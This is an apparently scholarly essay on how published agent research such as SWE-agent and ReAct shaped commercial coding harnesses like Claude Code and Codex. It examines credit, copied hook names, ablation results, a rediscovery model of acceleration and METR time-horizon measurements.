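"Building effective agents", by Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, advises developers to put as much effort into agent-computer interfaces as people put into human-computer interfaces, and uses the abbreviation ACI. In the acknowledgements, Schluntz and Zhang credit their experience of building agents at Anthropic and the insights of the company's customers, but do not mention SWE-agent.

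The engineers certainly knew about *SWE-agent*. Their guide refers to "our agent for SWE-bench" and retells the story of the file paths. The paper's full title includes the words "Agent-Computer Interfaces", so engineers who had just built on that project would hardly have needed to invent the phrase. They could in principle have coined it themselves, since it is a natural variation on "human-computer interface", and the Princeton group had read about human-computer interaction too.

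Anthropic therefore acknowledged SWE-agent in one document but left it out of the acknowledgements in another about two months later. As with system cards, the documents' different purposes probably explain this. Other evidence shows that the guide's authors knew the research, so this case shows unusually clearly that a missing credit does not necessarily mean the writers were unaware of the work.

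Omissions like this can mislead later writers. Early in their study of eleven harnesses, Barbaste and colleagues write that SWE-agent introduced the agent-computer interface. They later write that the concept was "introduced in" Anthropic's guide and that it "originates in this article". Other papers credit Princeton with the concept, including Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) and *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026).

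Robert Merton called this kind of mistake the palimpsestic syndrome, in which people credit an idea to the writer they learned it from and forget the earlier source. In this case, anyone who relied on the later passages would conclude that the idea began at a company and spread from there, although a university group had published it first.

### Three studies of source code

Source code shows what a harness does, whether or not its developers credit their sources. Three studies from 2026 examined source code in different ways. Barbaste and colleagues compared the versions of eleven harnesses available in July, about four million lines of code in all, and looked at the same seven parts of each, such as the loop, the tools and the safety controls. They had studied eight of them in April, so they could also see what had changed since then.

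Rombaut selected 13 open-source coding agents from 22 candidates, described one fixed version of each agent's code along 12 dimensions, and recorded the files and line numbers behind every claim. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) instead built a small agent called Ark. OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly all of Ark's 1,471 lines, and Valente reviewed them.

Code is especially useful for showing what a product does not contain. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses runs on LangChain or any other general-purpose agent library. LangChain helped spread ReAct among developers in 2023, but these companies did not import their loops from it. Their engineers could still have learned the method from LangChain and written their own version.

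The study also found that the harnesses search code with ordinary text search and similar tools, and that none uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Researchers have published several systems that retrieve code for a model, including RepoCoder, and tests for comparing them. This finding is much better evidence that companies left a line of research unused than a system card that doesn't mention the research would be. However, Barbaste and colleagues searched for known libraries and telltale file names, so they could have missed a company's private copy under another name.

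### Why so many harnesses look like ReAct

Barbaste and colleagues classify all eleven harnesses as variations of ReAct, based on what the code does. This classification does not show that the ReAct paper influenced the developers, who could have arrived at similar designs independently.

The result also depends on how broadly the researchers define ReAct. Rombaut found that 7 of 13 agents use a ReAct loop as their main control structure, and that 11 of the 13 combine several patterns, such as planning first or making repeated attempts. The two studies differ in both their samples and their definitions. Barbaste and colleagues count Aider as a variation of ReAct even though they report that it has no loop of tool calls. Aider's model writes edits, and the software applies them, checks the result and sends back any errors. Rombaut notes that Aider gives its model no tools to call and that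 the user decides which files to look at.

Even when two harnesses clearly share the loop, it is so simple that their builders could easily have reinvented it. The complete loop in Valente's Ark takes 18 lines, although those lines call functions in other parts of the program. Without its error handling and iteration limit, it comes down to this:

```
repeat:
    request = ask the model what to do next, given the task and history
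    if request is "finish": return the answer
    result = run the requested tool
    add request and result to the history
```

Anyone who wants a language model to work on a task has to solve the problems these lines address. The model can't run a command, so other software must do it. The model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the software has to send the history each time, and something has to end the process. If 95% of teams that had never heard of ReAct would write such a loop anyway, finding one in a product is almost no evidence that the team used the paper, because the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

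Ark did use published research. Valente set out to follow ReAct, and also relied on an OpenAI article about Codex and an Anthropic article about Claude Code. We know this from Valente's statement and could not have inferred it from Ark's loop.

The prompt is a better clue because it tells the model to reply under the headings "Thought", "Action" and "Action Input". The ReAct paper's own prompts put the input in square brackets after the action's name, whereas LangChain's version has a separate line called "Action Input". Ark's format may have come from LangChain, perhaps through Codex, whose training data would have included many such prompts. If so, Ark's author got part of the method second-hand despite having read the original paper, possibly without noticing.

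### Copied names and formats

A shared name can be better evidence of copying than a shared function because programmers can choose names freely. Many harnesses have hooks that run a user's scripts before and after each tool use, and Barbaste and colleagues list the names that different products give these hooks.

| Harness | Before a tool runs | After a tool runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | PreToolUse | PostToolUse |
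| Codex | PreToolUse | PostToolUse |
| OpenHands | pre_tool_use | post_tool_use |
| Mistral Vibe | before_tool | after_tool |
| OpenCode | tool.execute.before | tool.execute.after |

Mistral Vibe and OpenCode show that other sensible choices exist, which makes the exact match between Codex and Claude Code more informative. If a team working alone had a one in five chance of choosing the same name for each of six hooks, the chance of matching all six would be $0.2^6$, or about 1 in 15,600. The choices are not fully independent, since a team that writes "Pre" will probably also write "Post", but even three independent choices would all match only 1 time in 125.

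The match alone does not show who copied whom, but Barbaste and colleagues could also compare versions. In April, hooks for users were still a distinctive feature of Claude Code. By July, nine of the eleven harnesses had some form of them. The claim about Codex comes only from this study, but it is easy to check because OpenAI publishes Codex's code and Anthropic documents Claude Code's hooks.

OpenAI may have copied the names so that customers could switch products without rewriting their scripts. Codex can also import a user's Claude Code sessions and offers to convert the settings. OpenCode looks in Claude Code's folders for skills, which are packages of instructions for an agent, and OpenHands can read Claude Code's plugins. This copying shows that engineers studied a rival's product, but not necessarily that they learned how to build anything from it. Pi, a harness that works with many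 companies' models, does some of its copying to gain access. When a user signs in with a Claude subscription, Pi sends Anthropic the opening words of Claude Code's prompt and matches the capitalization of Claude Code's tool names.

The source code of Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, contains clearer evidence of learning from others' work. Its comments credit OpenCode for a way of matching edits, Codex for the handling of approvals, OpenClaw for a prompt and Goose for hints about context. Programmers write such comments for colleagues and have little reason to flatter or conceal, so the comments are some of the best evidence of use. However, all four sources are other harnesses, and the comments would not show whether any of them took its idea from a paper.

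Barbaste and colleagues are less consistent about which similarities arose independently. They say that the use of one agent to direct several others emerged independently across the harnesses, but they also report that OpenHands took the format of its task-delegation tool from Claude Code. When they compare the eleven systems with Anthropic's advice, they call them "independently developed", although their study documents extensive copying. If several harnesses copied one design, the eleven systems provide fewer than eleven separate pieces of evidence that the advice is sound.

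The same problem arises in judging whether Anthropic's guide influenced other companies. Barbaste and colleagues found that the harnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral closely match the patterns that Anthropic recommended. They leave open whether the companies followed the guide or learned the same lessons independently, and suggest interviewing the engineers. A company could also have copied Claude Code without reading the guide.

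### What the code leaves out

Evidence from Claude Code's source is weaker than evidence from the other ten harnesses. Anthropic has not released the source, so Rombaut excluded the product. Barbaste and colleagues worked from a copy that circulated publicly in March 2026, and they call this the least reproducible part of their study. The version customers were using in July was considerably different.

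The age of the copy is a more serious problem for tracing the product's origins. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, 13 months before the copy appeared. Cherny has said the team replaces all the code within about six months, so little of the original version is likely to have survived. Any evidence that a paper shaped the first version may have disappeared long before anyone outside the company could read the code.

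Teams also remove ideas that have worked. Martin describes a case in Anthropic's post on harness design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers made the harness clear the context and start afresh. The next model mentioned, Opus 4.5, did not have this problem, and the resets became "dead weight". Someone reading the code after engineers removed the resets would not know that they had once helped.

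Even published code can be incomplete. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI now sends Codex its instructions for each model from a server and keeps a copy in the program as a fallback. The company can therefore change how the agent behaves without changing the code that outsiders read.

The largest omission from harness code is how the model was trained. Anthropic reports BrowseComp scores of 43% for Sonnet 4.5, 68% for Opus 4.5 and 84% for Opus 4.6, all with the same method of summarising earlier context. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds information on the web. An outsider could read all of the harness code without learning what Anthropic did to produce the differences in score.

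### From Claude Code back to research

Products also influence research. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes a system that finds and repairs security flaws in software. The team, from Georgia Tech, KAIST, POSTECH and Samsung Research, won the US government's AI Cyber Challenge with it in August 2025. They state that Claude Code inspired one of the system's repair agents, which is called Claudelike.

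Anthropic released Claude Code while the team was preparing for the competition. Kim and colleagues tried it and attributed its strength to well-made file-editing tools and to sub-agents, which carry out a search or another small job and return only the result. This saves the main agent from keeping every intermediate step in its context. Claudelike has both features. Its sub-agents can read files but can't change them or start sub-agents of their own. Its editing tool requires the text being replaced to occur exactly once in the file, a rule that Anthropic described in October 2024.

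The team also recorded that it had rewritten the prompts and left out the tools for notebooks and for fetching web pages, which were no use for fixing flaws offline. A list of changes like this is much more informative than a citation because it separates what the team borrowed from what it changed, but companies that sell agents have little reason to publish one.

ATLANTIS also uses SWE-agent, as a separate repair agent. The Princeton project therefore influenced this system directly, and may also have influenced it through Anthropic's benchmark agent and Claude Code. If a company now built sub-agents like Claudelike's and cited Kim and colleagues, the citation would be accurate, but a reader could easily credit university researchers with an idea they had taken from a product.

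The team's tests also give a rare indication of how much the borrowing helped. Claudelike produced repairs that passed the team's checks for 27 of 34 flaws from a practice round. Another of the team's agents did so for all 34, so ATLANTIS would have repaired just as many of these flaws without Claudelike. The team kept improving its agents after seeing these tasks, which probably raised the scores, and Claudelike may have been more useful elsewhere.

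## Experiments that separate the method from the model

Source code can show that a harness contains a published method, but measuring how much the method helps requires running the agent with and without it. An experiment that removes or changes one component to measure what it contributes is called an ablation. Outsiders can run some ablations even on closed products, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models separately and anyone can put those models into another harness.

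### How the two effects interact

Researchers measure the effect of a harness by changing it while holding the model fixed, and they do the reverse to measure the effect of a model. Changing both often has a different effect from the sum of the two separate effects, as in this invented example of an agent's success rates.

| | Plain shell | Published interface |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 30% |
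| Newer model | 50% | 55% |

Suppose a company gained 45 points by moving from the older model in a plain shell to the newer model with the published interface. If it added the interface first, the interface contributed 20 points and the model 25. If it upgraded the model first, the model contributed 40 points and the interface 5. The interface therefore accounts for 44% or 11% of the gain, depending on which change came first.

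Let $S(m,h)$ be the score of model $m$ in harness $h$. The interaction is the difference between the interface's effects on the two models:

$$[S(\text{new},\text{interface}) - S(\text{new},\text{shell})] - [S(\text{old},\text{interface}) - S(\text{old},\text{shell})] = 5 - 20 = -15$$

If the interaction were zero, the order would not matter. Averaging the two orders would credit the interface with 12.5 points, but that share comes from an accounting convention rather than from the experiment.

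### Ablations from 2024

The Princeton paper *SWE-agent* tests its interface on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, the agent solved 18.0% of the tasks with the interface and 11.0% with only a Linux shell, a gain of 7.0 points. Both agents had a worked example in their prompts. The gain is 9.0 points when neither has one. The paper's introduction gives a gain of 10.7 points, but that figure compares an agent that had the example with a shell agent that did not.

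The group also changed parts of the interface one at a time. Without the special editing command, the score fell to 10.3%, slightly below that of the agent with no interface. With a search tool that showed results one by one, as code editors do for people, the agent scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% without any search tool. It tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or context. A company that took only the general idea of a search tool from the paper could therefore have made its agent worse.

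Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of the tasks in the same harness, five percentage points less than GPT-4 Turbo, but the group had developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo. The group reported no shell-only score for Claude, though it did report scores for both models with an older method, in which software retrieves relevant files and the model writes a fix without interacting with the computer.

| | Retrieval only | SWE-agent | Gain |
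|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.7% | 18.0% | 15.3 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.3% | 13.0% | 8.7 points |

Claude did better than GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval but worse as an agent. The gain from SWE-agent also depended heavily on the model, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the interface from that of the agent loop.

That autumn, Anthropic compared several Claude models on SWE-bench Verified using the same harness. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%, while the previous best result by any agent was 45%. That lead could have come from the model, the harness or both. The comparison among Claude models better isolates the model's effect, but Anthropic had optimised the harness for the upgraded Sonnet, which probably favoured it. Anthropic also noticed that this model corrected itself more often than older ones and was less likely to repeat a mistake.

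### Results with a minimal harness

In a post introducing a new leaderboard, SWE-bench (2025) recalled that building agents was once "all about working around tons of silly behavior" from models, such as rerunning a failed command unchanged. By July 2025, models needed much less help. SWE-bench announced that the 100-line mini-SWE-agent had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with only a bash shell and a simple ReAct loop.

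The Princeton group's shell-only agent had solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite the year before. The tasks and the details of the harnesses differ, but a gap of 54 points must come mostly from better models. So a company in mid-2025 did not need an elaborate published interface to build a capable coding agent. Barbaste and colleagues also observe that mini-SWE-agent's results are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger, though the models and dates differ. They add that the larger systems differ mainly in safety, error recovery, cost control and extensibility, which task-completion scores do not measure.

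SWE-bench now compares many companies' models by running them in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a full run on the latest models because the companies had not produced the scores themselves. However, version 1 of the harness extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses tool calling, and SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

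Changing the harness can also change the model. Claude Code uses Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for some actions. According to SWE-rebench, another leaderboard, this may explain how Claude Code ranked relative to Claude Opus 4.5. A comparison of Claude Code with a minimal loop may therefore involve different models even if both are labeled "Opus 4.5".

### Harnesses that agents rewrite

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that started with only a shell and rewrote its own harness. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved harness scored 75.6% and the original shell-only one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500, though the evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens. Barbaste and colleagues cite the system as reaching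 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but in the paper that figure is the Codex harness's score on Terminal-Bench 2.

The model, GPT-5.4, stayed the same for all ten rounds. In each round, an agent attempted every task twice, a second agent analysed the successes and failures, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks the edits would fix. The next round tested those predictions, and the system reversed edits that had not worked.

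Lin and colleagues then added single components of the evolved harness to the original harness. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3 and the middleware (code that steps in around the model's actions) by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3, partly because several components made the agent repeat the same checks.

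The evolved harness also helped other models. It added 10.1 points for a DeepSeek model, 6.3 for a Qwen model and 5.1 for a small Gemini model, but only 2.3 for GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can produce on its own what the harness would otherwise supply. The results only loosely fit this explanation, since the Gemini model was the weakest but gained about half as much as the DeepSeek model.

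A more basic objection is that Lin and colleagues improved the harness on the same 89 tasks they used to report the main result, and that the search involved many extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a corrected version of the benchmark and gave every method the same budget of five attempts or rounds. Averaged over three models, the starting harness scored 68.2%. Letting the model choose the best of five independent attempts raised this to 72.3%, while evolving the harness without access to the tests gave 67.4%.

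With access to the tests, the evolved harness scored 69.7% in a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the starting harness. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed, the score was 82.0% with the unchanged harness and 79.0% across the harnesses tried during evolution. Much of the apparent benefit of a new harness can therefore come from making more attempts. But evolution beat repeated attempts in long games with unfamiliar rules, by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, so the value of a harness also depends on the task.

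Wang and colleagues switched off an agent that Lin and colleagues' system had used to collect ideas from public material on coding agents before the edits began. Comparing the system with and without this agent would come close to measuring what published designs contribute. The two studies don't allow that comparison because they also differ in the number of rounds and attempts and in the version of the benchmark.

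### ReAct and Claude Code in PULSE

PULSE is a benchmark of questions about workplace projects, such as which promises from chats and meetings are still open. *Taking the Pulse of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test on 282 questions in which a ReAct agent scored 28.5 out of 100 and Claude Code scored 52.7. The score falls when an answer leaves out correct items or includes wrong ones.

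Claude Code performed nearly twice as well as the agent using the published ReAct method, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of its commercial harness because the model and search tools also changed. The ReAct agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, while Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they were comparing complete agents. To separate the effects, they would also have had to run the ReAct agent with Opus 5.5 and Claude Code's harness with gpt-5.6-sol.

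Another of their results suggests that the harness could account for much of the difference. When they gave gpt-5.6-sol the entire project history instead of making it search, it scored 53.3 on the same questions, about the same as Claude Code. Evidently, the OpenAI model had missed many questions as a ReAct agent because its search was poor. It is unknown how well Opus 5.5 would have done with the same search tools.

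The pilot also does not test the value of ReAct's central idea, because Claude Code runs a loop of the same general kind. In the PULSE results, "ReAct" refers to one particular research harness.

The main PULSE experiments are better ablations because Ding and colleagues kept the model and the agent fixed and replaced only the system that searched the project's text. On all 1,573 questions, the original search scored 31.4 and HippoRAG, which links facts in a graph, scored 30.0. Two published memory designs, Graphiti and A-MEM, scored only 18.3 and 16.6, mainly because they found less of the necessary evidence. These results fit Boris Cherny's account that Claude Code's developers considered elaborate memory designs and chose a text file. However, the experiments cover only one kind of question and came long after that decision.

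### Which parts of ReAct help

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct by deleting the thoughts from the examples in the prompt. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) repeated this test on newer models and added new ones. Their paper is the journal version of *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The table shows success rates in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The PaLM figures are from the original ReAct paper.

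| Model | Without thoughts | With thoughts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 45% | 71% | +26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | +13.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44% | 50.7% | +6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | −6.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0% | 26.7% | −43.3 |

ReAct's prompts helped some models, including PaLM, but badly hurt this version of GPT-4. Whether an engineer adopted or abandoned them might therefore have depended on which model the engineer tried them on.

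Bhambri and colleagues next moved all the thoughts in each example to the beginning, so that they no longer alternated with actions. Four of the five OpenAI models they tested did better, and Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse. They also replaced the thoughts with a placebo, an encouraging sentence with no information about the task. GPT-4's score rose from 26.7% to 36.6%, but Claude's fell from 56.6% to 30%.

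The examples mattered far more consistently. ReAct's prompts included two solved games of the same type as the one the model had to play. When Bhambri and colleagues used two examples of another type, such as heating an object instead of putting it somewhere, no model succeeded in more than 6.6% of games. They conclude that the models were mostly imitating examples and that the thoughts did little. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second is too strong for Claude, which lost almost half its successes when the thoughts became uninformative.

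The way the software read the models' replies also affected the results. GPT-4o, the fifth OpenAI model, failed every ALFWorld game, with or without thoughts, because it added explanations that the software did not accept. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to make the software more tolerant because they wanted to treat all models alike. This was fair as a test of the published prompts, but a company building a product would have fixed the problem. Some of GPT-4's trouble with thoughts may have had a similar cause. GPT-4 and Claude also played only 60 games each, so differences of about ten points between their scores could be due to chance.

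### Techniques absorbed into training

A technique that once needed a prompt or a harness can become part of the model. ReAct used examples in the prompt to make a model reason between actions, whereas OpenAI trained Operator's model to reason. If a developer tells such a model to think before acting and then deletes that instruction, the model will probably still think first, so the ablation will show almost no effect.

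Tool calling has a similar history. A good format for extracting commands from a model's text was valuable until companies trained models to return structured requests, which let mini-SWE-agent drop that part of its code.

SWE-agent's syntax checker is another technique whose value depends on the model. The checker rejected at least one edit in just over half of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full SWE-bench, and removing it lowered the score on SWE-bench Lite from 18.0% to 15.0%. It would add very little to a model that seldom makes syntax errors or quickly corrects them.

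A harness can also help produce the training data that makes it unnecessary. GPT-4 Turbo solved 54 of the 300 tasks with the interface and 33 with the shell. A company that collected successful runs to train its next model, as Yao and colleagues had done with ReAct, would therefore have got 64% more successful runs from the same number of attempts by using the interface.

Suppose a model trained on such runs solves 60% of tasks in a plain shell and 61% with the interface. An ablation would show a one-point gain from the interface. But if the model would have solved only 50% in a plain shell without those runs, the interface contributed 11 points, ten of them through training. To measure those ten points, the company would have to train a second model without the runs. Outsiders can't do this, and it would be very expensive at the scale of a leading model.

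A small effect today does not show that the effect was once large. Models may have learned to handle a shell from ordinary code and documentation, or from practice without any published interface. The best evidence would come from testing the technique on the models that companies had when they designed the product, but old models become unavailable. Bhambri and colleagues could not repeat the original ReAct experiments on PaLM because Google had withdrawn it.

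### What a perfect ablation would leave open

Suppose Anthropic removed the exact-match rule from Claude Code's editing tool and the agent's score fell by five points. That drop would measure the rule's value for one model on one set of tasks. It would be the same whether Anthropic had taken the rule from a paper, copied it from a rival or found it through its own trials, so the result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence about where the idea came from.

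Ablations can weaken a claim that a method sped up a product's release more than they can support one. If the method added nothing to the models the company had at the time, and the company did not use it in training either, it is unlikely to have improved the product enough to bring the release forward. If the method added 20 points, the company would have had a worse agent for as long as it lacked the method, but the experiment cannot show how long that would have been.

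The published methods that look most valuable in an ablation may include some that companies would soon have found for themselves, because large effects are easier to notice. On 300 tasks, a one-point gain is three tasks, which engineers could easily mistake for random variation between runs. A 20-point gain is 60 tasks, and a team that tried anything similar would notice it at once.

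## Estimates of how much sooner a capability arrived

If a method had not been published, how long a company would have gone without it depends on how soon someone would have found the same idea independently. An ablation cannot show this. A simple model can turn assumptions about the timing into an estimate of the delay, but reasonable changes to those assumptions move the estimate from less than a day to two years.

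### A model of rediscovery

Suppose a paper comes out today and a company puts its idea into a product $a$ months later. Without the paper, some team would have found the idea after $T$ months, where $T$ is random. If $T$ is longer than $a$, the paper brings the product forward by $T - a$ months. If $T$ is shorter, the paper saves no time, because someone would have found the idea before the company finished adopting it from the paper.

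The model assumes that discovery happens at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per month. The average wait is then $1/\lambda$ months, and the probability that nobody has found the idea by month $a$ is $e^{-\lambda a}$. A constant rate also means that past failures bring success no closer, so a search that has already lasted $a$ months will still take another $1/\lambda$ months on average. The expected acceleration is the probability that the paper saves any time, multiplied by the average time it saves if it does:

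$$E[\text{acceleration}] = \int_a^\infty (t-a)\,\lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = e^{-\lambda a} \times \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Let $a$ be 6 months. If the company's own team is the only one looking, and would need 24 months on average, the expected acceleration is $e^{-6/24} \times 24$, or 18.7 months. If five such teams work independently and a discovery by any of them spreads at once, the average wait falls to 24 / 5 = 4.8 months, and the expected acceleration is $e^{-6/4.8} \times 4.8$, or 1.4 months. Outcomes vary widely around these averages. The chance that the paper saves no time is 71% with five teams and 22% with one.

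Other assumptions matter just as much.

| Assumption | One team | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.7 months | 1.4 months |
| A rediscovered idea also takes six months to adopt | 24 months | 4.8 months |
| Teams keep their discoveries secret | 18.7 months | 18.7 months |
| The product must wait until month 27 for a good enough model | 7.8 months | Half a day |

If teams keep their discoveries secret, the company learns nothing from the other four, so the paper helps it as much as it would if those companies did not exist. The first product from any of the five would still arrive only 1.4 months sooner. A paper can therefore help one company a great deal while hardly changing when customers can first buy the capability.

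The last row uses the 27 months between the ReAct paper and Operator. Boris Cherny and Isa Fulford both suggested that their products were held up mainly by the need for better models. If Operator was too, most of the 27 months in which someone could have rediscovered ReAct had passed before OpenAI could have used it in the product. This calculation would not suit a published training method, because the method might have made the model itself ready sooner.

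The assumption of a constant rate is probably wrong too. Better models make it easier to try ideas, and a successful product draws more people into the search, so the rate is likely to rise over time. The teams are not fully independent either, since they read the same papers and may all overlook the same idea.

Most evidence that a paper influenced a product fits equally well whether one team or five were working on the idea. Suppose the company read the paper on the day it came out, cited it, and released a product based on it six months later, and its engineers truthfully confirm all this. These facts could all be true with or without the other four teams. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely would expect an acceleration of about 10 months. Nothing in the company's records about how it used the paper would change that estimate, even though the average acceleration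 is far from 10 months in either case.

It would help to know whether anyone else found the idea independently during those six months. If every team kept searching without reading the paper, the chance that none would succeed is 78% with one team and 29% with five, so a lack of discoveries would raise the odds of one team over five by a factor of 2.7. But teams generally stop searching once they have read the answer, and companies do not announce failed searches.

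### What measurements of progress can detect

If a paper sped up the development of AI agents in general, its effect might appear in measurements of what agents can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes a series of such measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

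At that pace, a one-month acceleration multiplies the time horizon on any given date by $2^{1/3.6}$, or about 1.21. An agent that would otherwise have had a horizon of 24 hours would have one of 29 hours. An acceleration of 1.4 months would make horizons 30% longer, and one of 18.7 months would make them 37 times as long. Even a 37-fold difference can't be observed directly, because nobody can see what the horizons would have been without the acceleration. A paper may also speed up one company's product without speeding up the whole field by the same amount.

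The smaller effects are well within the measurement error. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said its confidence intervals often extended by a factor of two in both directions, which is 3.6 months of progress either way at the current pace. The intervals were wider for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of about 13 months of progress.

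Those intervals come from an older set of tasks that were nearly too easy to measure the best models. As of January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). It has since introduced harder tasks, which may have narrowed the intervals, but these would have to be much narrower to reveal a 21% difference.

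The analysis alone can introduce errors of that size. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered them by up to 20%. METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. METR fits a curve that relates success to task length, and a few failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow, which raised the estimate for long tasks.

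The speed of progress is easier to measure than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A one-off acceleration raises the horizons without changing the doubling time, so it affects only the less reliable measurement.

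Researchers could use earlier models to predict what later ones would have achieved without the paper. METR's methods may overrate all of these models by a similar amount, in which case some measurement errors would cancel out. But the prediction requires a steady trend. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Someone who expected the historical rate to continue would have predicted growth of 3.3 times in a year, but the 2025 rate gives 6.5 times. That error is far larger than the effect of a one-month acceleration.

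Equal percentage gains may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A paper published while models were crossing the easier range could appear to have sped up progress even if it had no effect.

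Even a clear change in the trend would be hard to attribute to a paper, because so much else changed. According to ryan_greenblatt, companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning by August 2025 and had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. METR also chooses a harness for each model, such as ReAct, Claude Code or Codex, so its results reflect harnesses as well as models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. It found no speedup on one test of models without tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed one. The effect of a single paper on agents would be even harder to detect.

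Capabilities have also arrived sooner because AI now does some of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI). METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the change to AI doing research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) adds that some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Published research could have contributed to both causes, but the overall estimate does not show how much.

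### Asking companies about delays

Economists who study ordinary industrial products have the same problem, and one solution is to ask the companies. Edwin Mansfield surveyed firms about which of their new products they could not have developed without substantial delay if there had been no academic research. The answers are evidence of whether research sped up development, not only whether firms used it.

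In the rediscovery model, accurate answers to such a question would distinguish one team from five. If "substantial" means more than a year, a paper that takes six months to adopt saves that much only if nobody would otherwise have found the idea within 18 months. The probability of that is $e^{-18/24}$, or 47%, with one team and $e^{-18/4.8}$, or 2%, with five. A survey of many products could easily detect that difference, even though the companies' citations might be identical.

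The weakness of Mansfield's question is that managers have to imagine what would have happened without the research. They know what their own engineers were working on but may know little about what rivals were about to discover. They may also forget how hard a problem seemed before they read the solution. The question also covers academic research as a whole, so even perfect answers would not show the effect of a single paper or of a more open publication policy.

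The method could still help with AI agents. An interviewer could ask Anthropic or OpenAI how long each part of an agent would have taken to build without outside research, and what the engineers would have tried instead. But only a handful of companies build leading models, too few for the statistics that a survey of a large industry can support. A company might also understate the time that research saved if it wants credit for an invention, or overstate it if it wants governments to fund universities.

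### How the First World War cut scientists off

War sometimes cuts off access to research, which provides a real case to study instead of a hypothetical one. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies what happened after 1914, when World War I divided the leading scientific countries into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Allied scientists then boycotted their Central colleagues until 1926.

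Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, according to the library's entry stamps. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. In the rediscovery model, such delays increase $a$, giving scientists more time to find an idea themselves before they can read about it.

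After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that most scientists had not seen the newer work, rather than that they knew about it and refused to cite it.

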